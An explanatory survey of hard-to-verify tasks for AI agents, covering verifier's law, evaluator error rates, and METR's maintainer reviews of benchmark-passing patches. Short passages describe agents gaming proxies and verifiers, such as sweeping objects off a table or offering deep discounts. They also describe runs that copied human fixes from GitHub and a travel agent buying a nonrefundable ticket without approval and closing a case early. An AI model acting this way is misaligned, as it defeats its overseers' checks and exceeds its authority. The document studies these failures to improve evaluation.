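# Hard-to-verify tasks for AI agents in software, robotics and product strategy

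## What makes a task hard to verify

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as editing files, moving a robot arm or changing a price. Verifying its work means checking whether it did what the task required. A program can sometimes do this in seconds, as when a few lines of code check a Sudoku solution. A hard-to-verify task has no such check. Verifying it may require a busy expert's judgment, a trial with real hardware, or sales figures that arrive a year later. Developers train and test agents mostly with automated checks, so good results on tasks that have them are weak evidence of how agents will perform on the many tasks that don't.

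### Three tasks

A software agent has to fix a bug in an open-source project. It submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and one of the project's maintainers either merges it into the main code or closes the request. A household robot has to clear a kitchen table after a meal without breaking anything. An agent that manages a subscription service has to set a new price that brings in more revenue over the next year than the old price would have.

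| | Code change | Clearing the table | Pricing change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | A maintainer, usually after a test suite has run | A physical trial, which a person or a camera system scores | Paying customers, through a year's revenue |
| Time to a decision | Minutes to days | One trial, plus the time to lay the table again | A year |
| Cost of a decision | A skilled person's attention | Robot time, supervision, breakages | Revenue at risk for the whole year |
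| Noise | Maintainers disagree about good patches | Results vary with objects, light and layout | Seasons, competitors and advertising also move revenue |
| Can the action be undone? | Mostly; reverting the code does not undo harm to users in the meantime | A person can lay the table again, but a broken glass stays broken | The old price can return; customers who left may not |

Even in software, a merged change may not have been carefully checked. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of their creation, which leaves little time for careful reading, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. At Galaxy, a platform for scientific workflows, *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) found a median time to merge of 0.64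 days for pull requests with a requested reviewer and 0.28 days for those without. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reported that 50.2% of agent pull requests received no review comments, against 37.9% of human ones. It is also unclear whether someone who launches an agent and then approves its work is an independent reviewer. They are if the agent counts as the author, but if it counts as a tool, they are approving their own change.

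The evaluator is whatever decides whether work is done, such as a test program, a person, a physical trial, a market or a court. Acceptance is the evaluator's decision that the work is good enough to use. The true outcome is the result the task is meant to produce, such as software that works and stays easy to maintain. Merging code does not guarantee that outcome. A proxy is a measure that stands in for the true outcome and takes less time or money to obtain, such as passing tests, or new subscriptions in the week after a price change. In an agent loop, an agent acts, receives feedback and acts again until it stops or its budget runs out. Feedback inside the loop usually has to come from a proxy because the true outcome takes too long to observe. For example, a pricing agent that waited for the true outcome would complete only one cycle a year.

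### Learning from automated checks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, something scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more probable. When the score comes from an automated check, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes current agent training as relying heavily on it. If a model attempts a bug fix eight times and three attempts pass the tests, the algorithm can push the model towards those three. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the algorithm has no difference in scores to learn from, so practitioners routinely discard tasks that a model always or never solves. Checking speed also matters. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the model produced a proof step in milliseconds, but the checking program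 took seconds. If a software maintainer did the checking, it would take hours.

### Wei's verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, observes that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. This is true of Sudoku, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. For other tasks, checking a solution is harder than proposing one. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

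Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions. Objective truth means everyone agrees what a good solution is. The check must be fast, taking a few seconds, and scalable, so that it can handle many solutions at once. Low noise means the result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution. Continuous reward means it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, which a pass-or-fail result would not allow.

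The code change meets the first four conditions reasonably well if a good test suite is the evaluator, and Wei points out that averaging many pass-or-fail results meets the fifth. With the maintainer as evaluator, most of the conditions are no longer met, because maintainers disagree about what a good patch is, they take hours, and a project has only a few of them. Verifiability therefore depends on both the task and the evaluator. Wei allows for this when he notes that preparation, such as writing tests with ample coverage, can make checking easier. His claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly is less convincing. A layperson can see only that the pages load, and would miss security holes, lost data and code that nobody can maintain.

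People mostly agree on what a clear table looks like, and the number of items the robot puts away gives a graded score. But robot trials are slow and hard to scale. A test program that takes five seconds per check can produce about 17,000 verdicts a day, while a robot that takes ten minutes per trial can produce only 144, and getting more verdicts requires more robots.

The pricing change does well on continuous reward, where the code change is weak, because revenue is a number. Everyone can also agree on what revenue was, but not on what it would have been at the old price, and the task depends on that comparison. The pricing change fails badly on speed, scale and noise.

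Wei's list omits whether a new attempt can start afresh, which matters in both of these cases. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in November 2025 that AI can practise a task if its environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable (quoted in Willison, 2025). "Efficient" and "rewardable" overlap with Wei's conditions, but "resettable" does not. Neither a kitchen with a broken glass nor a customer base that has seen a price rise can be fully reset.

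The mechanism behind Wei's law is sound, but no one has measured whether the relationship is proportional, as the law states. Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* makes the related point that tasks of real-world relevance seldom have a short right-or-wrong answer. The abstract of a Scale AI talk, *New Frontier of AI*, does draw the comparison, with rapid gains where correctness signals are easy to get and limited progress where verification is weak or delayed, but the company sells AI training data and evaluations and so has an interest in that diagnosis. A small experiment in a forum post, *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*,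 points the other way. It gave one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years and found steady partial progress on work that a pass-or-fail judgement would have recorded as useless for most of that time. The earliest attempts were so far off that a check would have had nothing to grade. One task proves little, but it suggests that part of what looks unverifiable is only work that is not yet good enough to check.

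### The sources of difficulty

Tasks can be hard to verify for unrelated reasons. A survey of agent training, *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), groups creative writing, policy-making and healthcare as easy to generate and hard to verify. But readers of a poem disagree about taste, a policy may take years to show its effects, and a wrong treatment injures someone, so a remedy for one of these problems does not help with the others. *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about how scholars should train, likewise separates slow feedback, poor measurement, dependence on the observer, dependence on values, and sources with an incentive to deceive. Even before these problems arise, the goal may be unstated. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but hard to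 check. For example, "clear the table" doesn't specify what to do with a half-full glass of wine, and checking the result can't settle that.

Expense is probably the easiest difficulty to address, because money can buy more reviewers, robots and supervised trials, but it still limits which tasks can be automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that a task can be safely automated only if the agent's cost of doing the work is below the wage for it and the human cost of verifying the result is below a ceiling. Making the agent cheaper helps meet the first condition but not the second.

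Delay is a different problem because spending more money rarely shortens it. The same paper uses thalidomide to illustrate "shaky" verification, because chemists could synthesise the drug before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. The result of a slow task can still be checked eventually. A pricing agent's twelve-month forecast is hard to check today but will be easy to check in a year, provided someone kept a record of it.

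Random variation can hide a decision's effect even after the results are in. Suppose a price change adds 2% to yearly revenue, while everything else moves revenue up or down at random with a standard deviation of 10%. Revenue then rises in about 58% of years, compared with 50% if the change had no effect. It would take about a hundred such years for the average effect to be two standard errors above zero. Repetition reduces the noise, but it may do so too slowly to be useful unless the company finds a better comparison than the previous year's revenue.

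Subjective disagreement looks like noise, but repeating the review does not remove it. If 70% of competent reviewers would accept a patch and 30% would reject it, and no further information would change their minds, then a program that always gives the same verdict on that patch can match at most 70% of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate where some disagreement is irreducible. Disagreement that disappears once reviewers have the missing context, such as the project's plans for next year, is a milder problem. In practice, both kinds of disagreement are mixed with each other and with noise. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared maintainers' decisions with SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades patches by running a project's tests. According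 to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, the study included human-written patches known to be good, without telling the reviewers which they were. The automated grader passed all of these and the maintainers approved 68%. That figure alone does not separate refusals based on taste from those caused by missing context or random reviewer error.

Physical risk makes checking dangerous. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes digital rollback, which restores an earlier state, from physical compensation, which responds to a consequence that has already happened. Software can return to a snapshot after a failed test, but if a robot drops a glass, someone can only clean up the pieces. The distinction also applies to pricing, where an apology and a refund compensate customers but don't undo what happened.

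Acceptance may also depend on who submits the work. At Galaxy, maintainers merged 88.74% of 44,785 human pull requests and 63.72% of 4,195 from bots other than Dependabot, a tool that updates software dependencies. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found merge rates of 57% for agents and 65% for people among patches meant to make code faster. These gaps may reflect something other than prejudice. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) interprets the lower merge rate of bot-written pull requests as a sign of lower quality or a poor match with the project's needs, and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that merge decisions reflect both technical and social processes. None of these comparisons holds the patch constant. Separating prejudice from differences in the patches would require submitting the same change under different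 names.

The last difficulty is that an agent may be able to influence its own evaluation. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested automated verifiers for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It found that two earlier verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, accepted at least 45% and 22% of failed work, respectively. The paper's own verifier cut that rate to near zero and agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, *Veritas* (2026) found that verifiers written by an AI system mainly rejected correct solutions, while the benchmark's official verifiers more often accepted wrong ones. Rejecting correct solutions wastes good work, but an agent can learn to exploit a verifier that accepts wrong ones.

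A measure tends to lose its link to the goal once someone optimises it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a camera scores a robot by how few objects remain on the table, the robot can get full marks by sweeping everything onto the floor. If new subscriptions in the first week are the proxy for yearly revenue, an agent can score well by offering a deep discount. Both measures may have tracked the goal quite well before anyone optimised them. Exact checks have the same problem because they cover only the conditions that somebody wrote down. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which trained agents against machine-checkable rules, reports 71 training runs that completed the task while breaking a rule. In 26 of them, the program applied the rule correctly but refused a legitimate action, because the rule did not express what its author wanted.

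### Four levels of success

Even a fast, inexpensive and incorruptible evaluator needs a specific definition of success, and there are several. Wang and colleagues, who propose an "Agentic Living Lab" for testing agents that act on someone's behalf, distinguish four levels, none of which implies the next. Run completion means that the agent got to the end of its procedure. Task success means that it reached the stated goal. A service is fulfilled when the agent also stayed within its authority, met its obligations to other parties and left the required evidence. Stakeholder value means that the people concerned are better off after accounting for any burdens the work placed on them.

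Wang and colleagues' main example is a software travel agent. Two runs end with the same itinerary at the same price. In one, the agent obtains approval before buying a nonrefundable ticket, keeps the provider's confirmation that the trip is accessible, and closes the case only after an authorised reviewer has accepted the evidence. In the other, it buys the same ticket without approval, copies an unverified accessibility claim into the plan, and marks the trip complete while an obligation is still open. A check on itinerary and price would score the two runs the same. The example is enough to show that a correct outcome doesn't guarantee a correct process, but it was constructed and the paper reports no measurements, so it can't show how often this happens.

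The step from fulfilment to value is the easiest to overlook. When the quantities share a unit, Wang and colleagues suggest subtracting five items from the accepted benefit: the direct cost of the service, the cost of recovery, the human attention required, any remaining loss, and costs to outsiders. A patch that saves a maintainer three hours but takes four to review and repair can be correct, properly authorised and merged, and still leave the maintainer an hour worse off. Similarly, the robot may clear the table perfectly but require someone to stand beside it with a hand on the stop button. Wang and colleagues also require evaluators to state whose benefit they are counting and over what period. For the pricing change, either choice can reverse the answer. Revenue may be up after three months because annual subscribers cannot leave yet, and the customers who stay are paying more for the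 same service.

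## What it means for such a task to be solvable

Theories of solvability usually start from tasks that a program can check quickly. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) calls a task auto-verifiable if it comes with two algorithms, one that checks whether a step is allowed and one that scores any finished solution. Both must run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Planning a delivery route qualifies because a program can quickly confirm that the van visits no customer twice and add up the distance, even though finding the shortest route through hundreds of customers may be very hard.

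For the code change, a program can check whether each edit is allowed, but if a maintainer is the evaluator, no algorithm computes the score. Maintainers also disagree, so there may be no single score to compute. The robot's steps are harder to check than its result. A camera can score the finished table fairly well, but whether a grip will crack a glass depends on details missing from the robot's model of the scene, so the robot may find out that a step was not allowed only by taking it. For the pricing change, a program can easily check each step by refusing prices outside an agreed range, but no program can compute the score from the finished state, which doesn't include revenue at the old price.

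Polynomial time also leaves out waiting. It counts computing steps, so adding up twelve months of invoices is a fast check even though the invoices take a year to arrive.

A fast check also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the solution. Astorga and colleagues prove that if the best solution is equally likely to be any of N possibilities, the agent's chance of naming it is at most (I + log 2) / log N, where I is the information the agent has collected about the solution. With a million possibilities and a target of 90% success, the agent needs at least 16.9 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the agent needs at least 17 answers. So few are enough only if each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. If the evaluator can only check whether a particular candidate is the best one, the agent has to try about 900,000 candidates to reach 90%.

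### A budget criterion

Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, turns this kind of reasoning into a test of solvability. An agent can solve a problem if its budget is at least the "effective cost":

effective cost = (total information needed ÷ information gained per action) × cost per action

Lutati sets the total information needed equal to the entropy −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), where p is the fraction of candidates that are acceptable. This entropy measures the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen candidate is acceptable. The information gained per action is how much the action's result reduces that uncertainty.

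This entropy measures uncertainty about whether a given candidate is acceptable, not how hard it is to find an acceptable one, although comparing a budget with a predicted requirement is sensible. The entropy peaks at one bit when half of all candidates are acceptable. When one in a thousand is acceptable, it falls to 0.011 bits, because guessing "unacceptable" every time is nearly always right. Directly after noting the peak, Lutati states that problems with rare solutions require more information. That is true of finding a solution, and the log N in Astorga and colleagues' bound grows as solutions become rarer, but the entropy in the formula shrinks.

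Dividing by the information gained per action doesn't correct the estimate. A test that shows whether a candidate is acceptable removes all of the uncertainty in question, so the ratio is one and the predicted number of tests is one, however rare acceptable candidates are. But an agent that draws candidates at random when one in a thousand is acceptable needs a thousand tests on average to find one.

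Lutati also proves that the effective cost is only a lower bound on the expected cost, so a budget that covers it may still be far too small. Even a budget equal to the expected cost can fail. If one candidate in a thousand is acceptable, 1,000 random tries find one 63% of the time, and a 90% chance of success takes 2,302 tries. The paper derives a budget for a chosen probability of success, but computing it requires the smallest average information gain the agent will get at any step, which nobody is likely to know in advance.

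The experiments give the criterion little support. In the first, search programs coloured small graphs so that no two neighbouring points shared a colour, and the predicted number of steps never exceeded the actual number. But in every reported setting the prediction equals the number of points in the graph, and a search that colours one point per step can't finish in fewer steps than that. In the second, a language model estimated the slope of a line from noisy measurements. Feedback arrived immediately in both experiments, so neither tests the criterion with a slow evaluator. The paper's estimation procedure also replaces the entropy in the original definition with one that describes where the acceptable solutions lie, so the experiments don't test that definition.

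### Five properties of an evaluator

A more useful definition states a probability of success and describes the evaluator. A task is solvable for an agent if the agent can reach acceptance with a stated probability within a stated budget of time, money and evaluator decisions. Five numbers then describe the evaluator:

- the cost of a decision
- the delay before the decision arrives
- the false-accept rate, which is the share of bad work that the evaluator accepts
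- the false-reject rate, which is the share of good work that it rejects
- the number of decisions available

The last of these can be smaller than the budget divided by the cost, because a maintainer may stop reading an agent's patches after the third bad one, however much the agent's owner is willing to pay.

Delay limits how many rounds an agent can run in sequence, learning the decision on one attempt before making the next. Ignoring the agent's own working time, a two-minute test allows about 260,000 rounds a year and a 90-day outcome allows four. Money can buy more decisions per round, for example by trying ten prices in ten cities, but with a 90-day outcome the agent can still learn from the results only four times a year. Getting the 17 answers in the million-candidate example one after another would take 34 minutes with the test and more than four years with the 90-day outcome.

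A fast evaluator can still accept mostly bad work. Suppose 10% of an agent's candidates are good, and the evaluator judges both good and bad candidates correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are good and the evaluator accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 90 of the 900 bad ones, so half of what it accepts is bad. If only 1% of candidates are good, about 92% of what it accepts is bad.

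The agent could submit a new candidate each round until one is accepted. Each submission has an 18% chance of acceptance, so four 90-day rounds give a 55% chance of acceptance within the year, but only a 27% chance of ending up with good work. A two-minute evaluator with the same error rates gives a 91% chance of acceptance after 12 rounds, or 24 minutes, but half of the accepted work is still bad. A claim that an agent can solve a task therefore means little without the evaluator's error rates, which may vary because maintainers differ in how strict they are.

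In this example, false accepts matter much more than false rejects. If the evaluator never rejected good work, the share of accepted work that is bad would fall only from 50% to 47%. Cutting the false-accept rate from 10% to 1% would lower it to 9%.

Checking the same work several times can reduce errors, depending on how one combines the verdicts. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a wrong answer that passes a single check with probability 1/4. If the majority of three independent checks decides, the answer passes with probability 5/32, or about 16%. If one pass out of three is enough, it passes with probability 37/64, or about 58%. An agent that resubmits the same work until somebody approves it effectively uses the one-pass rule. The majority figure assumes that the checks are independent, but three calls to one model judge may all make the same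 error, which voting doesn't remove.

### Accepted, solved and shown to be solved

Evaluators sometimes wrongly accept or reject work, so whether a task is accepted is separate from whether it is solved. A task is solved if the work brings about the true outcome, even if nobody has noticed. It is shown to be solved if there is enough evidence to convince a reasonable doubter. Suppose a new price raises yearly revenue. The company might accept it after a good first quarter or abandon it after a bad one, but neither decision changes whether the price works. Showing that it works could take decades, because random swings in revenue can hide the effect.

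Showing that an agent is reliable requires observing many outcomes. If an auditor follows 59 randomly chosen pieces of its accepted work to their true outcomes and finds no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the accepted work is good. When each outcome takes 90 days, running 59 trials one after another takes over 14 years, while running them independently from the same start date takes 90 days. Parallel trials are a good way to demonstrate reliability, though they give the agent no extra rounds in which to improve.

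A larger sample helps only if the evaluation measures the right thing. Lu gives a rule for deciding whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. The average measured gain must exceed the desired gain plus a margin for sampling error and an allowance for the difference between the evaluation and real use. The margin can be calculated statistically, but setting the allowance requires outside knowledge. In one of Lu's examples, a proxy always shows a gain of 1 while the true effect is a loss of 1, so collecting more data only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

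Some tasks, such as sales forecasts, eventually get ground truth, and anyone who recorded the evaluator's decisions can then count its errors. Other tasks never get ground truth. No later event settles whether a product strategy was the best one available, because nobody sees how the rejected strategies would have performed, and experts may argue for decades about whether a research programme was conceptually sound. On such tasks one can measure how often evaluators agree, but evaluators who agree may all be wrong.

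Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, described a partial remedy in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). Researchers take a real answer, deliberately add a flaw, and randomly show evaluators either the original or the flawed version. They can then count how often evaluators miss the planted flaw, even if the researchers themselves don't know whether the original was any good. The count applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and Leike notes that the flaws people introduce may be easy to find.

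Waiting doesn't help when the goal is unstated. Lu considers an evaluator that cannot tell which of two goals applies and must never accept wrong work, whichever goal applies. If no output satisfies both goals, the evaluator has to reject everything. For example, a robot can't both empty a half-full glass of wine and keep it, but a single answer from the household settles which to do.

### Better search and wider acceptance

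An agent may score higher after an update because it has become better at finding acceptable work, or because its evaluator can now accept solutions to tasks that were previously out of bounds. Lu separates these explanations by defining two sets of tasks. A system's native reach contains the tasks for which the evaluator would accept some solution under the default permissions and supporting information. Its closure frontier contains the tasks for which the evaluator would accept some solution under any permissions and information the system's rules allow. A task can belong to either set even if the agent is unlikely to find an acceptable solution.

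The main theorem compares a system with its successor. Suppose the successor's evaluator accepts a task only on the basis of records that the old evaluator would also have accepted for that task, and the old rules already permitted all of the successor's default records. Then every task in the successor's native reach was already inside the old frontier. To go beyond that frontier, an update has to change what the evaluator accepts or which records the rules permit. The proof is elementary, as Lu acknowledges. In practice, the theorem specifies what someone has to demonstrate to claim a new capability rather than better search.

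An experiment on small logic programs illustrates the difference. The larger programs have seven operators, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR, so there are 2,187 possible programs. A search that tries them in a fixed order needs 1,094 evaluator calls on average to find the right one. If each rejection comes with an input on which the candidate failed, the search can skip every other candidate that would fail on that input, and the average drops to 10.42 calls. Both methods can reach all 2,187 programs. If the rules allow edits to only four of the operators, no search can reach more than 81 of them.

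If each call took 90 days, 1,094 calls would take 270 years and 10.42 calls would take less than three. Informative rejections are therefore most useful when the evaluator is slow. But Lu's experiment needed fewer calls because the counterexamples were exact, and customers who cancel a subscription rarely say what price would have kept them.

The theory also depends on assumptions that hard-to-verify tasks often break. What counts as correct must stay fixed, and the evaluator must be sound, meaning its complete procedure accepts only correct work. Where chance affects a check, every submission must pass either at least two thirds of the time or at most one third. A patch that half of all maintainers would approve breaks this condition. A model judge that is consistently wrong about some answer can meet the condition and still be unsound. Lu does not claim that the results apply to deployed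 language-model agents, and the experiment used no neural model.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Evaluators have a chance of keeping up as agents improve if checking work is generally easier than doing it. Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* calls this "a very general principle" and applies it to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In a talk, Leike notes that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and that shoppers can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. He allows for exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and he doubts that anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he claims more narrowly that evaluation is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

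John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that people believe verification is easier than generation because they are thinking about problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Those examples can't show that verification is easy for other problems. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

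One reply is that a customer doesn't have to accept arbitrary work. If it isn't clear that a program stops, the customer can send it back or ask for a proof that it does. The same reply works for some other apparent counterexamples. It is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recognise the result as a product of two primes, unless whoever made the number also supplies the primes.

This reply is weaker when the claim covers every possible input, or when the author may be hiding something. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) studies procedures that translate one computational problem into another. Having to check that such a procedure is right for every input of a given size adds to the difficulty of the two problems themselves. A short proof can sometimes remove that added difficulty. But Lu shows that if every such claim had a short proof that a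 program could check quickly, two classes of problems that most complexity theorists believe to be different would be the same.

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare finding true statements about a program with checking proposed ones. They prove that the two problems are equivalent when the set of possible statements is finite. A checker can then find the true statements by testing each one in turn. But this equivalence concerns only computability, and testing every statement may take far too long to be useful.

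Bugs can be easier to confirm than to find. If an AI assistant names the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault, a reviewer can usually confirm it. Leike wants to build on this in levels, first training assistants on tasks that people can evaluate unaided, then using those assistants to help evaluate harder tasks. He reports an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they also saw model-written critiques, though he describes the effect as still fairly subtle. He also says it is hard to know when to trust the assistant.

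The objection is that confirming each reported bug doesn't show that no others remain. Defenders of the principle can ask for an example of a security hole that a reviewer couldn't recognise even after someone pointed it out. Few such holes are known, but this is weak evidence that they are rare, since people would mostly fail to notice them.

The general principle is therefore too strong. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* claims more carefully that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and the same holds for the three recurring tasks. Recognising a clear table is easier than clearing one. An agent can propose a price in seconds, but finding out whether the price was good takes a year. For the code change, the difficulty of evaluation depends on what the maintainer has to establish. Confirming a reported bug is often easier than writing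 the patch, but certifying that the patch has no bugs may be harder.

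## Expert reviewers compared with automated tests

People can find out how much an automated check misses by regrading work it has already scored. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tried this twice on code changes.

### Patches that pass the tests

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 used 18 issues from two large open-source repositories, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. Maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue, and METR scored its code with the tests the human author had written for the original fix. The agent couldn't see those tests, which made them hard to game. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human's solution on GitHub.

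The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its pull requests and found that none were ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts left untested | 91% | 100% |
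| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed were much more likely to do the main job, but they had the other problems about as often as patches that failed. Only four patches passed, so one different verdict would change a percentage for that group by 25 points. The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the original maintainers took to do the whole job, so a passing patch could still save time if reading it and finding its faults took less than the remaining 52 minutes. METR describes these estimates as very rough.

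The "none mergeable" result also reflects a demanding standard. Both projects are mature, have hundreds of contributors, and require documentation and test coverage that a smaller project might not.

### Blinded review by maintainers

METR's own staff reviewed the patches in the August study. For the March 2026 study, METR recruited four people who maintain the code, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 issues. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's grader runs two sets of tests on each patch, tests that should start passing once the bug is fixed and tests that passed before and should still pass.

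The maintainers reviewed 296 patches for 95 of those issues, written by Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The automated grader had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and asked them to review it as they would any pull request, but without the project's usual automated checks. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

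The 68% approval rate mentioned earlier is for 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, so a single rejection is fairly weak evidence that a patch is unusable. Most of the rejected human patches seem to have been close to mergeable, since the maintainers rated around 85% of all 47 as at least four fifths of the way there.

METR corrects for the maintainers' strictness by dividing their acceptance rate by 0.68. Its results imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the automated grader and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, a raw gap of 34.9 points. The correction raises the 23% to 34% and narrows the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

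The division is correct if maintainers reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they accept some bad ones, fewer than 34% of the agents' attempts were good. Maintainers may also have recognised a few of the human patches, which had been part of these projects for some time. In that case, 68% is too high and the corrected gap is too large. Neither error seems likely to remove a gap of this size.

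METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that the grader rejected. The 31 failing patches support this assumption, since they included a wrongly rejected fix for only one of 27 issues. But METR did not choose the patches at random, and the sample is so small that the true rate of wrong rejections could still be above 10%.

Some rejections were only about code quality, such as verbose code or a disregard for the project's conventions. But The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stressed that many were for functional errors, where the patch broke something else or passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. The tests therefore measure only part of what maintainers want, and they also miss some of the functional errors they are supposed to catch.

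The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than 3.5, but maintainers also found more passing patches that left the issue unsolved. With Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, though many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Claude models.

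It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if one counts only models that were the best available when released, and in scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than the automated score. The trend therefore depends on which models and projects one includes. There is a gap regardless, of 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the unusually large gap in pytest could reflect either the project or its reviewer.

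METR also converted both scores into a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about 50 minutes based on the automated grader and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. These estimates are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but METR considers it a robust finding that the automated grader greatly overstates the time horizon.

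The agents may still have been capable of mergeable work, and METR does not claim otherwise. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would usually revise. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no replication with later models seems to have appeared, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

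### Work that no program can score

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with work that has no test suite. Its 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, product design, video and game development, and most are jobs that freelancers had already completed for pay. Each includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

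Evaluators decide whether the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. Three evaluators judge each case by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving each project its own rubric, a written list of criteria. They dropped the rubrics because work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. They also ruled out automated graders, which they judged unable to examine such varied files.

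When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Many of the failures were obvious without expert review. Files were corrupted in 17.6% of deliverables, and 35.7% were incomplete, including videos that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A simple program could have rejected many of these, but it couldn't have identified the 45.6% of deliverables that were of poor quality or confirmed that any of the rest were good enough.

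The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. When nearly all the work fails, evaluators can agree just by rejecting nearly everything. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. A separate comparison, in which evaluators chose between two agents' deliverables or called a tie, is a better test. They agreed on 56.9% of these comparisons, against 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners in only 5.9%. To keep false accepts from outnumbering the few real successes, Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success.

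Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder both give 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Import AI dates the update to July 2026. The new runs also used stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

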